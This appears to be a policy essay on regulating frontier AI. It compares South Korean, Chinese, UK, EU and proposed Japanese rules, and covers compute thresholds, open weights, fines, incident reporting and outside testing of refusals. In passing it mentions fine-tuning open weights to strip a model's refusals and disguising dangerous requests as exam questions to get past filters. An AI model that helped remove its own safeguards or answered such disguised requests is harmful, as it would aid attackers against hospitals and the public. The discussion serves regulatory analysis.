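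Meanwhile, general UK laws cover some harms. The privacy regulator can demand information from a developer that handles British people's personal data. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can fine a covered service up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. That is far more than South Korea's maximum, but Ofcom's powers concern illegal and harmful content on certain kinds of online service, so it cannot use them to make OpenAI test an unreleased model for nerve agent risks.

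### What each state can demand from abroad

Suppose criminals use an American company's model to shut down hospitals, and patients die. The deaths would probably be serious enough for South Korea's ministry to investigate despite the grace period. But it could use its safety powers only if the system met all three conditions in the decree. Otherwise, it might have to look for a breach of another duty, such as the duty to notify users.

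In Shanghai, the regulator would probably first ask how the hackers had reached the service, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. The 2023 measures let the regulator have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules. If the company had registered, officials could make it explain its training data and algorithms, correct the fault or suspend the service. China's most effective power over a foreign developer is therefore to keep it out of the market, but this does little to stop attackers who use the model from another country.

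In London, police could pursue the criminals, and UK AISI could ask the developer for access to the model and its safety tests, but no AI law would require the developer to agree.

| | South Korea | China | United Kingdom | Japan's 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance before public release | No | Yes, for most public chatbots | No | No |
| Information about safety | Required if the system meets three conditions | Regulator can demand details of data and algorithms | By agreement | Required after serious harm or on demand |
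| Changes to an unsafe service | By order, if the conditions are met | By order | By agreement | By order, after a recommendation |
| Penalty under AI rules | Up to 30 million won | Suspension, or penalties under other laws | None | Amount undecided |

Japan's outline most resembles the Korean Act. Both would cover foreign companies, combine a general safety duty with official orders, and penalise developers that defy the authorities. They differ in how they use the number of local users. In South Korea, a company with one million daily users can be required to appoint a representative, but the safety duty depends on the system itself. Under Japan's outline, a company with too few users would be exempt from the safety duty.

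Like China's rules, the outline focuses on services offered to people in the country and relies on official guidance about what a model must refuse. It leaves out China's clearance before release and its political tests, and it lists weapons and uncontrolled behaviour among the dangers companies must prevent. The larger role for Japan AISI is closer to the British approach. If Japan AISI can examine only the public version of a service, it will still need developers' consent to find dangers before release, as UK AISI does.

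## How should a law decide which models and developers it covers?

Japan's government wants its amendment to cover highly capable AI services, but it has not decided how to identify them. According to 日本時事新聞, its working group had a table on 11 November 2026 that listed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. In its own paper a week later, the group gave no numerical threshold but called for clear criteria that let companies predict whether they have duties.

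A good criterion can be measured before a model harms anyone, is hard for developers to evade, and roughly separates dangerous models from harmless ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, treats any threshold as a compromise between what deserves regulation and what people can measure. A threshold divides companies sharply even though most risks rise gradually. For example, EU law presumes a systemic risk in a model that took 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train but not in one that took 9.9 × 10²⁴, although the first is hardly more dangerous.

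### Estimating training compute

Developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is about how many operations training takes per parameter for each token. Two are for multiplying by the parameter and adding the result to a running total, and about four are for working backwards to find how the parameter contributed to the error. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, but it is accurate enough to distinguish 10²⁵ operations from 10²⁶.

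Take a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model is above the EU line and below the American one.

A mixture-of-experts model is divided into many parts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so N should include only the parameters that are active for each token. Suppose another hypothetical model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Counting all trillion parameters would wrongly give 1.8 × 10²⁶, above both. Japan's 2024 draft suggested the number of parameters as a measure of scale, and by that measure the second model is much larger than the first, though its training took only a quarter of the computation.

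The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) defend using compute as a threshold because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. Separate thresholds would be easier to avoid, since a developer could build a slightly smaller model and train it for longer. The Commission still calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

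Compute meets the first demand, early measurement, very well. A developer has to reserve its chips in advance, so the Commission expects it to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer reports it to two significant figures and explains its method. If it is below, the developer has to keep counting in case the actual total exceeds the threshold.

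The number is harder for anyone else to check. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify a developer's figure or to find out whether the developer has disclosed every relevant run. A developer could also split one run across several reporting boundaries, so that no single report showed the total. A large training run is difficult to hide completely because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity, but officials who know that a company owns 20,000 chips don't know how it used them.

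### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper arguing for a worldwide ability to halt frontier training, recommends compute thresholds but concedes that this progress would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year.

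| Time | Training compute for the same capability |
|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

If a capability first appears in a model trained at the American compute threshold, the compute needed to reach it would fall below the EU threshold soon after the second year. A slower decline would only delay this. If the requirement halved each year, the same capability would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, which is still above the EU threshold but only an eighth of the American one.

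Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the compute they use doubles about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years. If that continued for another three years, a company that now trains with 10²⁶ FLOP would use 6.4 × 10²⁷, and developers well behind the leaders would routinely use more than 10²⁶.

A fixed threshold therefore misses more and more models with today's dangerous abilities, and covers more and more developers that are no longer at the frontier. Moving the threshold makes one of these problems worse. If legislators lowered it to keep covering models with a particular ability, the law would also cover many small companies. They could instead raise it to keep pace with the leading developers, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects, so that the rules affect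 only a small number of frontier systems.

Whether a law's threshold should rise as the most advanced models improve depends on the hazard. A rising threshold is defensible for hacking, because hospitals can repair the software flaws that older models can find, so last year's hacking model may become less dangerous. It is much less defensible for chemical weapons, because no similar repair can protect the human body from a nerve agent. A model that could guide an amateur through making one in 2026 will still be able to in 2029, when perhaps a hundred companies could afford to train its equal.

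The EU's law classifies a model by whether it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects that level to rise over time. In 2029, a provider might therefore argue that its model was too far behind the best to qualify, even if it could give competent help with making a nerve agent. If the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law would presume that it qualified and the provider would have to prove otherwise, but the definition would support the provider's argument.

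### What the count leaves out

Compute thresholds date from a time when developers got most of a model's ability from one very large training run on existing text. Developers now have several other ways to improve a model, and lawmakers have to decide how each one counts.

Reinforcement learning is the easiest to include. The developer gives the model problems, scores its attempts and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating each token of an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. Suppose the hypothetical mixture-of-experts model generates 3.5 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on all of them. The training raises the total from 8.8 × 10²⁴ to 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Counting the generation as well brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold.

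Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data before release, so the computation a model uses to write training data should probably count. The Commission also treats a provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle and expects the provider to add it to the total, so a developer can't restart the count by renaming the improved model. But even a perfect count would not show whether the extra training had made the model better at writing poetry or malicious software.

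Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, is harder for a compute threshold to handle. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of a teacher's output would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while training the teacher might have taken a hundred times as much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation among the techniques that could defeat a threshold. The student may not match the teacher in every ability, but it could still be dangerous because a criminal needs only one of them.

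For a distilled model, testing the student seems better than adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total. A law that added the two would cover a company that had distilled a powerful model into a small homework helper with no dangerous knowledge. The company also might not know the teacher's total if it had bought the outputs from another developer's service.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses at run time, though a model can often solve harder problems by writing out more intermediate steps or trying many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that they all attach duties to training a model and none attach duties to running one. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding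 a model, or using an unusually large amount of computation at run time.

A threshold for total run-time computation would mostly measure popularity. An attacker who used the 49-billion-parameter model from the example to generate a billion tokens while searching for a way into a hospital would use about 10²⁰ FLOP. Ten million pupils who each generated a thousand tokens of homework help would use ten times as much. A more useful rule would require testers to give the model as much time and as many attempts as a determined criminal could use, because a ten-minute hacking test reveals little about what the same model could do in a week.

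### Alternatives to compute

Legislators have other criteria to choose from, and each makes different mistakes.

| Criterion | Who is wrongly caught | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A company whose expensive run produced a poor model | A company that distilled a dangerous ability into a small model |
| Capability tests | A developer whose model passes weapons exams but gives no practical help | A developer whose testers looked for the wrong thing |
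| Company revenue | A large, established firm with a harmless model | A rich startup that has not sold anything yet |
| Training cost | A company that paid too much for its chips | A company with cheap or subsidised chips |
| Number of users | The maker of a popular homework helper | A seller of hacking tools with forty customers |
| Official designation | A company whose model officials misunderstand | A company officials have never heard of |

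Capability tests measure danger most directly. If a model can guide an amateur to a working nerve agent, it hardly matters how much computation went into it. But nobody can fully test a model before it exists, and by then thieves may already want its weights. A law that required safety testing only of models that had already failed a safety test would also be circular, because someone would first have to test every model, including thousands made by students and hobbyists.

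Another objection to capability tests is that they can't reveal failures the testers didn't think to look for. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects them as the main trigger and would instead use them to recalibrate the compute threshold. This is a fair point against relying on tests alone. Compute doesn't reveal unknown hazards either, but it can identify the developers whose models deserve a wider search.

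The tests should measure a model's abilities without its safeguards, because a company could otherwise use filters to avoid the law and then remove them. The European Commission takes this approach when a provider contests a classification, and does not accept existing or planned precautions as a reason to exempt a model. A company's precautions should count when officials assess whether it has carried out its duties.

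A simpler version compares models with one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading developers, covers general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Including systems helps because a model with search tools and a long time to work may do much more than the model alone. The drawback is that a company could lose its legal duties because a competitor had released something better, even though its own model was as dangerous as before. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges problems with time limits and notes that regulators more often use compute, revenue or spending.

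Revenue is a good measure of who can afford to comply. California also counts affiliates' revenue, so that a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting into smaller companies. But a startup can raise billions of dollars before it has any customers, and a revenue threshold wouldn't cover it. A threshold based on annual research spending would cover that startup, as well as a company that trained twenty models, each just below the compute threshold, and combined them in one product.

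SB 1047 used training cost alongside compute. Legislators are familiar with monetary thresholds, but the same training run becomes cheaper as chips improve, and companies can dispute whether to count failed experiments and engineers' salaries. A threshold in FLOP at least means the same thing in every country and year.

Official designation is the most flexible criterion because officials could respond to a dangerous distilled model within weeks, without waiting for parliament to adopt a new formula. However, they could only designate models they knew about. They could also exempt a national champion or target a company that had embarrassed a minister. Japan's government would have to designate companies whose growth it is also trying to promote, so it would need published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal.

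Most laws combine several criteria, and their reach depends on whether they join them with "and" or "or". South Korea requires all three of its conditions to be met, while the EU requires only that a model exceed the compute threshold or that the Commission designate it. Each condition added with "and" exempts more of the harmless developers but also more of the dangerous ones.

### Japan's combination of capability and use

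Japan's outline would cover only those who meet both a capability test and a domestic-use test, but reports describe the second test differently. Infobae reports that a service would need enough Japanese users to pose a risk, while VOV reports that a provider would have to exceed a set number of users.

Suppose a foreign startup trains a model that is extremely good at finding flaws in software. The startup sells access to forty security companies, three of them in Japan. Someone steals a password from one of the Japanese companies and uses the model to attack hospitals in Japan.

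If the law applied only at 100,000 users or more, the startup would have had no duty under it to prevent or report the attack. If coverage depended instead on whether use in Japan posed a risk, officials could reasonably decide that three customers were enough for the law to apply, because one stolen password could close several hospitals. The flexible wording matches coverage to the danger much better, but the startup might not know in advance that the law applied to it, and the working group wanted companies to be able to predict that.

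There is a reasonable argument for counting users if would-be attackers are spread evenly across services. If one person in a million wanted to carry out such an attack, a chatbot with ten million users would have about ten of them, and a service with 10,000 users would probably have none. But criminals would look for the service that helped them most, so a small but highly capable one might attract more of them than its size suggests.

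The provider would also need to know whom to count as a user. A foreign developer whose only Japanese customer was Benesse could report a single user, even if a million children used the homework helper built on its model. The outline makes the upstream provider responsible for safety in such cases, so the count should include users of the finished product.

One solution is to lower the user threshold for more dangerous models. The law might cover an ordinary powerful chatbot only once it had a million Japanese users, but cover a model that passed a test for expert hacking once it had a single paying customer. Infobae, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, reports that the amendment would also make companies verify the identity or attributes of people who use AI with strong hacking abilities. That precaution is well suited to the startup with forty customers, but it would have no effect there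 if the law didn't cover companies that small.

The startup might drop its three Japanese customers, and Japan would lose a tool that could help its hospitals find flaws before criminals do. To limit this risk, Japan could accept the tests and reports the startup has already prepared for another government.

Japan's planned exemption for specialised services is more promising. The EU excludes many specialised models because they lack generality. In the Commission's examples, models that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only play chess, forecast the weather or transcribe speech are not general-purpose models. But a model that only designs toxic molecules could be very dangerous. Japan's exemption would depend on whether the service poses little risk, so officials could exempt the weather model and still regulate the one that designs toxic molecules.

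### Open weights and modified models

A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them, close a criminal's account or add a filter to copies on other people's computers, so any duty meant to prevent severe misuse has to apply before publication. That favours criteria such as training compute and capability tests over user counts, which are nearly useless here because the model has no outside users before publication and nobody can count the people who run private copies afterwards.

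The EU gives open-source developers lighter duties because published models help researchers and make a good deal of information about the models public. The exemption depends partly on the licence. A developer loses it by forbidding commercial use, for example, or by requiring companies with many users to get a separate licence. These distinctions make sense for an exemption from paperwork, but they matter little to the risk of a terrorist using a model to make weapons, because a terrorist would ignore the licence. It is sensible that the exemption ends when a model has systemic risk.

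Google requested equal standards for open and closed models, but open developers would find them harder to meet. A closed service can run a model with dangerous abilities and block most attempts to use them, while an open developer has to make the weights themselves resistant to misuse. That burden reflects a real difference in risk, but it is harder to justify when equally capable weights are already widely available, because withholding another set would do little to stop a criminal.

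Anyone with the weights can also train them further. Suppose a hobbyist downloads the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model and trains it on 100 million tokens of examples in which it answers dangerous questions. This takes 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Under the Commission's one-third threshold, someone who modifies this model becomes the provider if they use more than 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hobbyist has used one fifty-thousandth of that, and so would not become the provider even if the new version no longer refuses anything.

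The Commission used a fraction instead of a fixed amount because a fixed threshold would be more lenient toward people who modify small models, since training a small model on a given set of data takes less computation than training a large one. That reasoning works for modifications meant to improve a model in general, but it works badly for removing refusals, which changes how dangerous a model is far more than it changes its general ability.

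The one-third figure is only an indication, though. The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so officials could still argue that removing the refusals makes the hobbyist a provider. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which may read the Act differently.

Two companies can also each stay below the EU's systemic-risk threshold when their combined training exceeds it. If one company trained the 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP model and another added 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first company would be below the threshold, and the second would have used less than a third of the original training compute. Neither would normally have the stricter duties unless the Commission designated the model.

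The original developer is usually best placed to deal with small modifications, because it can reproduce them before publishing the weights. For example, it can remove the model's refusals and test whether the model then gives useful help with a weapon. Whoever makes a larger modification should be responsible for it. The Commission justifies its one-third rule in a similar way, saying that the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive changes will affect the risk. Under the guidelines, a website that only hosts the files does not become the provider, and it would know even less about the risk than the original provider does.

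### Testing compute as a first filter

Despite its faults, there is a good case for using compute as a first step. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls it an "initial filter". Regulators use a simple number to pick out the few developers whose models deserve attention, then look more closely to decide what each of them should do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stresses that this spares developers below the threshold the burden. Officials also get a warning before training finishes, which no test of a completed model can give them.

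Whether a low compute threshold works depends first on how much it costs developers who are covered unnecessarily. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the two-week run on 20,000 chips that reaches the EU threshold would cost about $14 million. A notification and a $500,000 series of tests would add less than 4%. Yearly audits and defences against foreign intelligence services could cost a developer of that size far more, so crossing a low threshold should trigger notification and testing before any more expensive requirements.

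To reduce false positives, the Commission raised its lower threshold, for general-purpose models, to 10²³ FLOP. It did so after concluding that its examples below that level came from academic and non-profit groups that had trained models only for research. The correction was sensible, but the Commission was judging which developers the law should burden and did not rely on evidence that their models were safe.

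The defence of compute thresholds as a first filter also depends on what happens to models below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate those models, so compute does serve as a first filter. In South Korea and California, compute sets the law's boundary, which arguments for using it as a filter do not justify. *Beyond Training* reports that even researchers sympathetic to thresholds want them combined with capability evaluations and monitoring after release.

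Japan could avoid this mistake fairly easily by using a low compute threshold to decide who must notify the government, having Japan AISI test the most worrying models, and letting officials designate a smaller model when they have evidence that it is dangerous. It should set the compute figure by cabinet order rather than in the statute. If the threefold rate in the earlier example is even roughly right, a number chosen in 2027 will be badly out of date by 2030, and the cabinet can revise an order much faster than parliament can pass another amendment.

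## How can the duties be enforced, especially against foreign companies?

Most of the services that Japan's amendment is likely to cover run on models built abroad. Taira, who led the LDP's AI project team in 2024, said in a 2026 interview with Nippon.com that Japanese companies would find it extremely hard to compete with large foundation models such as Google's Gemini. The foreign models' weights, their safety test records and the engineers who could explain both are mostly in the United States or China, where Japanese officials can't search offices or seize documents.

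### Proving carelessness and proving disobedience

Suppose criminals used a foreign company's model to shut down Japanese hospitals, and the company had hardly tested whether the model could be used for hacking. To impose a direct penalty, officials would have to establish what counted as adequate testing when the company released the model, then show that the company did less. They would need the test records and the exact version the criminals used, which the company may since have replaced. They would also need experts to explain to a judge why, for example, forty simulated attacks were too few, and the company would hire its own experts to dispute this. If the penalty were a criminal fine, a prosecutor would have to prove all this beyond reasonable doubt.

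An indirect penalty needs much less evidence. Officials must show that they lawfully demanded a report, that the company received the demand and that it missed the deadline. They can prove this without knowing anything about AI, which is a good reason for a government with few AI specialists to choose this approach.

Under an indirect scheme, officials don't have to prove past fault, but they still need the expertise to decide how safe a service must be before they can order a company to make it safer. An order to "strengthen safeguards" would be nearly useless, because the company could add one filter and claim to have obeyed. A better order might require the service to refuse at least 95% of a secret set of hacking requests by a certain date. Officials writing that order would have to know that the requests were realistic and that the company could meet the target without also refusing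 to help the hospitals' own security engineers.

This procedure is also slow. If officials allowed two weeks for a report, a month for their own tests, two weeks for a reply to their recommendation and a month to carry out the order, three months would pass before anyone could penalise the company for keeping weak safeguards. By then the company might have replaced the model, so an order should also cover later versions with the same fault.

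### What the company keeps

According to Jiji Press, a business that broke Japan's privacy law could keep its profits as long as it stopped after receiving a recommendation or order from the privacy commission. In April 2026, the government sent parliament a bill to impose surcharges on companies that repeatedly obtain or use personal data improperly. The surcharge would roughly equal what the company had gained. Business groups feared that surcharges would make companies overcautious, so the government limited them to large cases, such as selling data on more than 1,000 people.

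In November, the same government proposed an approach for AI that it had found too weak for some abuses of personal data. The problems differ because officials can calculate the profit a company makes from selling a list of patients. A developer that skips a safety test mainly gains time, and nobody can reliably estimate how much money it makes by releasing a model a month early. A surcharge equal to the profit would therefore work badly for AI, but a fine based on revenue would not require a profit figure.

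Japan could also combine direct and indirect penalties. It could directly penalise conduct that is easy to define, such as lying to officials, concealing a serious incident or running no safety tests at all. Disputes about whether the tests were good enough could still begin with a recommendation. This would weaken the worst incentive in a purely indirect scheme, which is for companies to stay silent and hope that officials never ask.

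### Five minutes of revenue

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The figure is unaudited and projects recent sales over a whole year. At that rate, the company would take in about $133,000 a minute, enough to cover most of the maximum penalties very quickly.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
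| South Korea | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 9 seconds |
| Japan, as reported by Nikkei | ¥100 million (about $627,000) | 4 minutes 42 seconds |
| California, per violation | $1 million | 7½ minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 22½ minutes |
| EU | 3% of turnover ($2.1 billion) | 11 days |

The Japanese figure may change, since Infobae notes that the official outline gives no amount. The European figure overstates what a fast-growing company would pay because the Commission uses turnover from the previous financial year.

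If proper tests cost $5 million and the maximum fine were $627,000, a company that cared only about money would skip the tests even if it were certain to be caught. A 1% chance of a $2.1 billion fine, however, would be an expected loss of $21 million, so the company would run them. Few companies are that cynical, and most worry about their reputation, but penalties exist mainly for companies that other motives do not restrain.

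A fixed maximum fine would also be hardest on Japanese startups, the companies Japan most wants to help. A startup with annual revenue of ¥1 billion would take more than a month to earn the ¥100 million maximum that Nikkei reported. A fine set as a percentage of sales would treat the startup and OpenAI more equally, and Japan already uses this approach in its 2024 law on smartphone software, which allows surcharges of 20% of the relevant sales in Japan. If OpenAI earned 5% of its revenue in Japan, which is only an assumption, a fine of 3% of its Japanese sales would be $105 million, or 167 times the maximum Nikkei reported.

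Repeating a fine can make up for a low maximum. If officials could fine a company ¥100 million for each day it disobeyed, a year of disobedience would cost it about $229 million. That is only 0.3% of $70 billion, but the fines would continue until the company obeyed.

### Fines that nobody can collect

American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' fines, so to collect a fine Japan would usually need assets in Japan that it could seize. Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition built on photographs from the web, shows the difficulty. The French, Italian and Greek privacy regulators each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had no office in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch regulator saw no sign that the company was changing its conduct, so it began to examine whether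 it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

Japan can enforce the duties more easily against OpenAI and Anthropic, because both have subsidiaries and paying customers there. But a Tokyo sales office may not hold the model's weights or its test records. A Chinese developer may have no staff, customers or bank account in Japan, even if a Japanese company has downloaded its model's weights.

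A local representative solves the narrower problem of delivering formal orders to a foreign company. Officials may need another state's consent to deliver an order on its territory, but they can hand one to a representative in Tokyo the same day. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) describes South Korea's representatives as points of contact with regulators. A law firm that only forwarded letters to the developer would add little, so a useful representative would keep copies of safety tests and have access to an engineer who could answer urgent questions.

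The social network X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024, during a dispute over court orders to suspend accounts. Brazil's Supreme Court demanded that X appoint a legal representative and blocked the service when it did not. X then appointed one and paid about $5 million in fines, and the court restored access after more than five weeks. The block secured compliance after fines alone had failed, but it also cut off millions of Brazilians who had done nothing wrong, and critics accused the court of censorship.

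### What Japan has learned from foreign platforms

Japan has had some success with milder measures. Since 2021, its telecommunications law has required foreign companies that provide communications services in Japan to notify or register with the government and appoint a representative there. Officials can publish the names of companies that break the law. Japan's company law also requires foreign businesses that operate continuously in the country to register, but large technology companies ignored this requirement for years. In 2022, two ministries asked 48 of them to comply. Google, Meta and others registered within months, although the maximum fine was only ¥1 million.

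Apple later accepted a much more expensive duty. To comply with the smartphone law, it allowed rival app stores on iPhones in Japan in December 2025. Its large Japanese sales and the 20% surcharge probably both influenced that decision.

These cases are encouraging, but officials could easily check whether the companies had complied, by looking at a company register or trying to install a rival app store. Officials in Tokyo cannot see whether a developer in San Francisco tested its model for biological hazards, so a company might promptly appoint a representative and answer every letter but still neglect the tests.

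Regulators needed a different method for companies with little to lose in Japan. In early 2025, the financial regulator asked Apple and Google to stop offering the apps of several foreign cryptocurrency exchanges that had served Japanese customers without registering. Apple removed five exchanges' apps from its Japanese store. The same approach would make an unsafe chatbot harder to find, though people could still reach it through a website.

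### Threatening a service that people need

Public contracts may be worth more to AI companies than the fines would take from them. According to the Japanese company Timewell, the government planned in December 2025 to provide generative AI to 100,000 public servants. At an assumed price of $30 per person a month, a contract to supply all of them would bring in $36 million a year, about 57 times the fine Nikkei reported. The government could require incident reports and safety tests in such a contract without waiting for parliament, but those terms wouldn't bind a company that didn't want the contract.

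Bad publicity works in a similar way. A Japanese bank might drop a supplier that officials had named for hiding an attack, because it would have to justify keeping that supplier to its own regulator. Someone who sells hacking tools to criminals might welcome the same announcement because it could attract customers.

Losing access to the market is the most severe threat, but Japan can't easily block a service the way Brazil did. Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, which is partly why a plan to make internet companies block pirated manga sites failed in 2018. It would be easier to make the company stop selling in Japan, provided it cared about obeying Japanese law.

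The threat could also hurt Japan more than the company, because a Japanese order to suspend a model would harm any Japanese hospitals and power companies that depend on it. Nippon.com's interviewer recalled that in June 2026 the American government demanded that Anthropic temporarily close worldwide access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Taira replied that importing countries could hold out for several months if oil stopped coming through the Strait of Hormuz, but would lose access to Fable 5 immediately if Washington ordered it shut down. The US government can therefore cut off access to an American developer's model within a day, which Japan may be unable to do at all.

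A narrower order would be more believable. Officials could require a company to close the accounts involved in an attack, stop accepting new users, or restrict its hacking functions to verified security staff. The hospitals could keep using the rest of the service.

Some companies might withdraw before officials ordered anything. Meta kept its social network Threads out of the EU for five months in 2023 because it was unsure how to comply with European rules. OpenAI would be unlikely to abandon $3.5 billion of Japanese revenue, the assumed figure above, to avoid spending $5 million on tests, but a startup that earned $2 million in Japan might well leave. Larger companies could also delay releasing their best models in Japan, and during the delay Japanese hospitals might have weaker tools for finding software flaws than attackers abroad.

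### Fifteen days or seventy-two hours

Enforcement also depends on when officials find out that something has gone wrong.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | One of four defined incidents, most of which require actual harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York and Illinois | The same kinds of incident | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe one happened |
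| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| South Korea | Safety work on systems that meet the three conditions | No deadline for reporting accidents |
| Japan's outline | Serious harm or a concrete risk of it | Undecided |

A 72-hour deadline works only if companies may send incomplete reports. Suppose a provider discovers on Tuesday morning that someone is using its model to attack three hospitals. By Friday morning it should be able to tell officials which version of the model the attacker used, which flaw the attack exploited, whether the accounts are closed and whom to call. That is enough to warn other hospitals. The provider may not yet know who the attacker is or why its filters failed, and requiring those answers within 72 hours would encourage guesses.

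Japan could require a quick notice first and a full analysis later, as its privacy rules already do for leaks of personal data. Under those rules, a company must send the privacy commission a first report within about three to five days and a full one within 30 days, or 60 if it suspects a deliberate attack.

The trigger also determines how many reports officials receive. If a provider with ten million Japanese users closed one account in 10,000 each year for suspected hacking, it would close 1,000 accounts a year. Reporting each one as a "concrete risk" would give officials about three reports a day from that provider alone, most of them useless. They could instead ask for reports only when there was an identifiable target or someone had found a new way around the safeguards.

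Google wanted any duty to report AI incidents to fit with existing cyber rules. It had a point, because an attack on a power company could produce several reports. A cybersecurity law passed in 2025 requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks, and the privacy commission would also need a report if customers' data leaked. The AI provider's report would still add information, because the provider knows what the attacker asked the model to do, while the power company knows which of its machines failed. A shared form and a single office to receive it would save companies work while preserving both accounts.

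Companies will write more frankly in their reports if they expect officials to keep the details confidential, since a hospital suing a company, for example, would want to read its report. Officials can publish a warning about a software flaw without naming the company, and keep the analysis of its safeguards confidential. Indirect penalties also encourage frankness, because a company that reports its own weak filters isn't admitting an offence under the AI law.

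### How to find what a company has left out

A dishonest company might send every report on time but leave out its worst test result, such as a finding that its model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. Officials who demanded information would discover this result only if they asked the right question and the company answered truthfully.

A power to inspect premises would work better against companies that keep their records in Japan. Inspectors could examine computers at Sakana AI's Tokyo office, but at OpenAI's Japanese subsidiary they might find little more than contracts and marketing plans. Members of the government's working group feared that rules Japan couldn't enforce abroad would mainly burden Japanese companies, and an inspection power could have that effect. Officials could reduce this disparity by requiring foreign providers to show their records over a secure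 connection, with an engineer present to answer questions.

Private auditors can work across borders more easily, because a company can agree by contract to let them into its headquarters. An audit to find a missing test might go as follows.

1. The auditor lists the tests the company ran from its computer logs, not from its report to officials.
2. The auditor picks some tests at random and runs them again.
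3. The auditor interviews the people who tested the model, without their managers.
4. The auditor compares all of this with what the company told the government.

The nerve agent test should appear in the logs even if nobody mentioned it in the report, but the auditor would find it harder to judge whether the company had run enough tests.

Auditors may also be dishonest. Accountants at ChuoAoyama, one of Japan's largest audit firms, helped the cosmetics and textile company Kanebo falsify its accounts. In 2006, the financial regulator suspended much of the firm's audit work for two months, and the firm never recovered. Auditors of AI developers will also be tempted to please the clients who pay them, so someone must be able to check their work and bar dishonest ones from the profession.

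Unlike inspectors and auditors, a state institute can test the public version of a service from Tokyo without entering anyone's premises, perhaps with an ordinary paid account. Japan's outline would require services to refuse dangerous requests, and this is much easier to check from outside than whether a company protects its model weights.

Such a test needs many requests. If an institute sends n independent requests and the model refuses them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 refusals, the rate could still be 1%, and at that rate a criminal who asked 1,000 times could expect about ten useful answers. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, the institute would need about 30,000 refusals in a row. It would also have to guess how criminals phrase their requests, since a model that refuses a plain request may answer one disguised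 as a chemistry exam.

To test a model without its filters or before its release, the institute would still need the developer's consent or a legal right to deeper access.

日本時事新聞 reports that the working group wants officials to protect trade secrets. Officials can do this without settling for whatever a company chooses to disclose. They could begin with a summary and ask for full test results only if something looked wrong. A specialist could read the most sensitive documents on the company's computers without taking copies. Officials would also have to keep their test questions secret from the developer.

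### Who would do the checking?

Japan AISI is part of a public information technology agency and has no power of its own to demand a model. The government wants to expand it. It had a few dozen staff in 2025, and Timewell describes a target of 200, which would match UK AISI.

| | Japan AISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A few dozen in 2025; target of 200 | About 200 | More than 125 in 2025, for all its tasks |
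| Money | Part of a small governance budget | About £66 million a year in 2025 | From the Commission's budget |
| Can demand access to a model | No | No | Yes |
| Can penalise a developer | No | No | Through the Commission |

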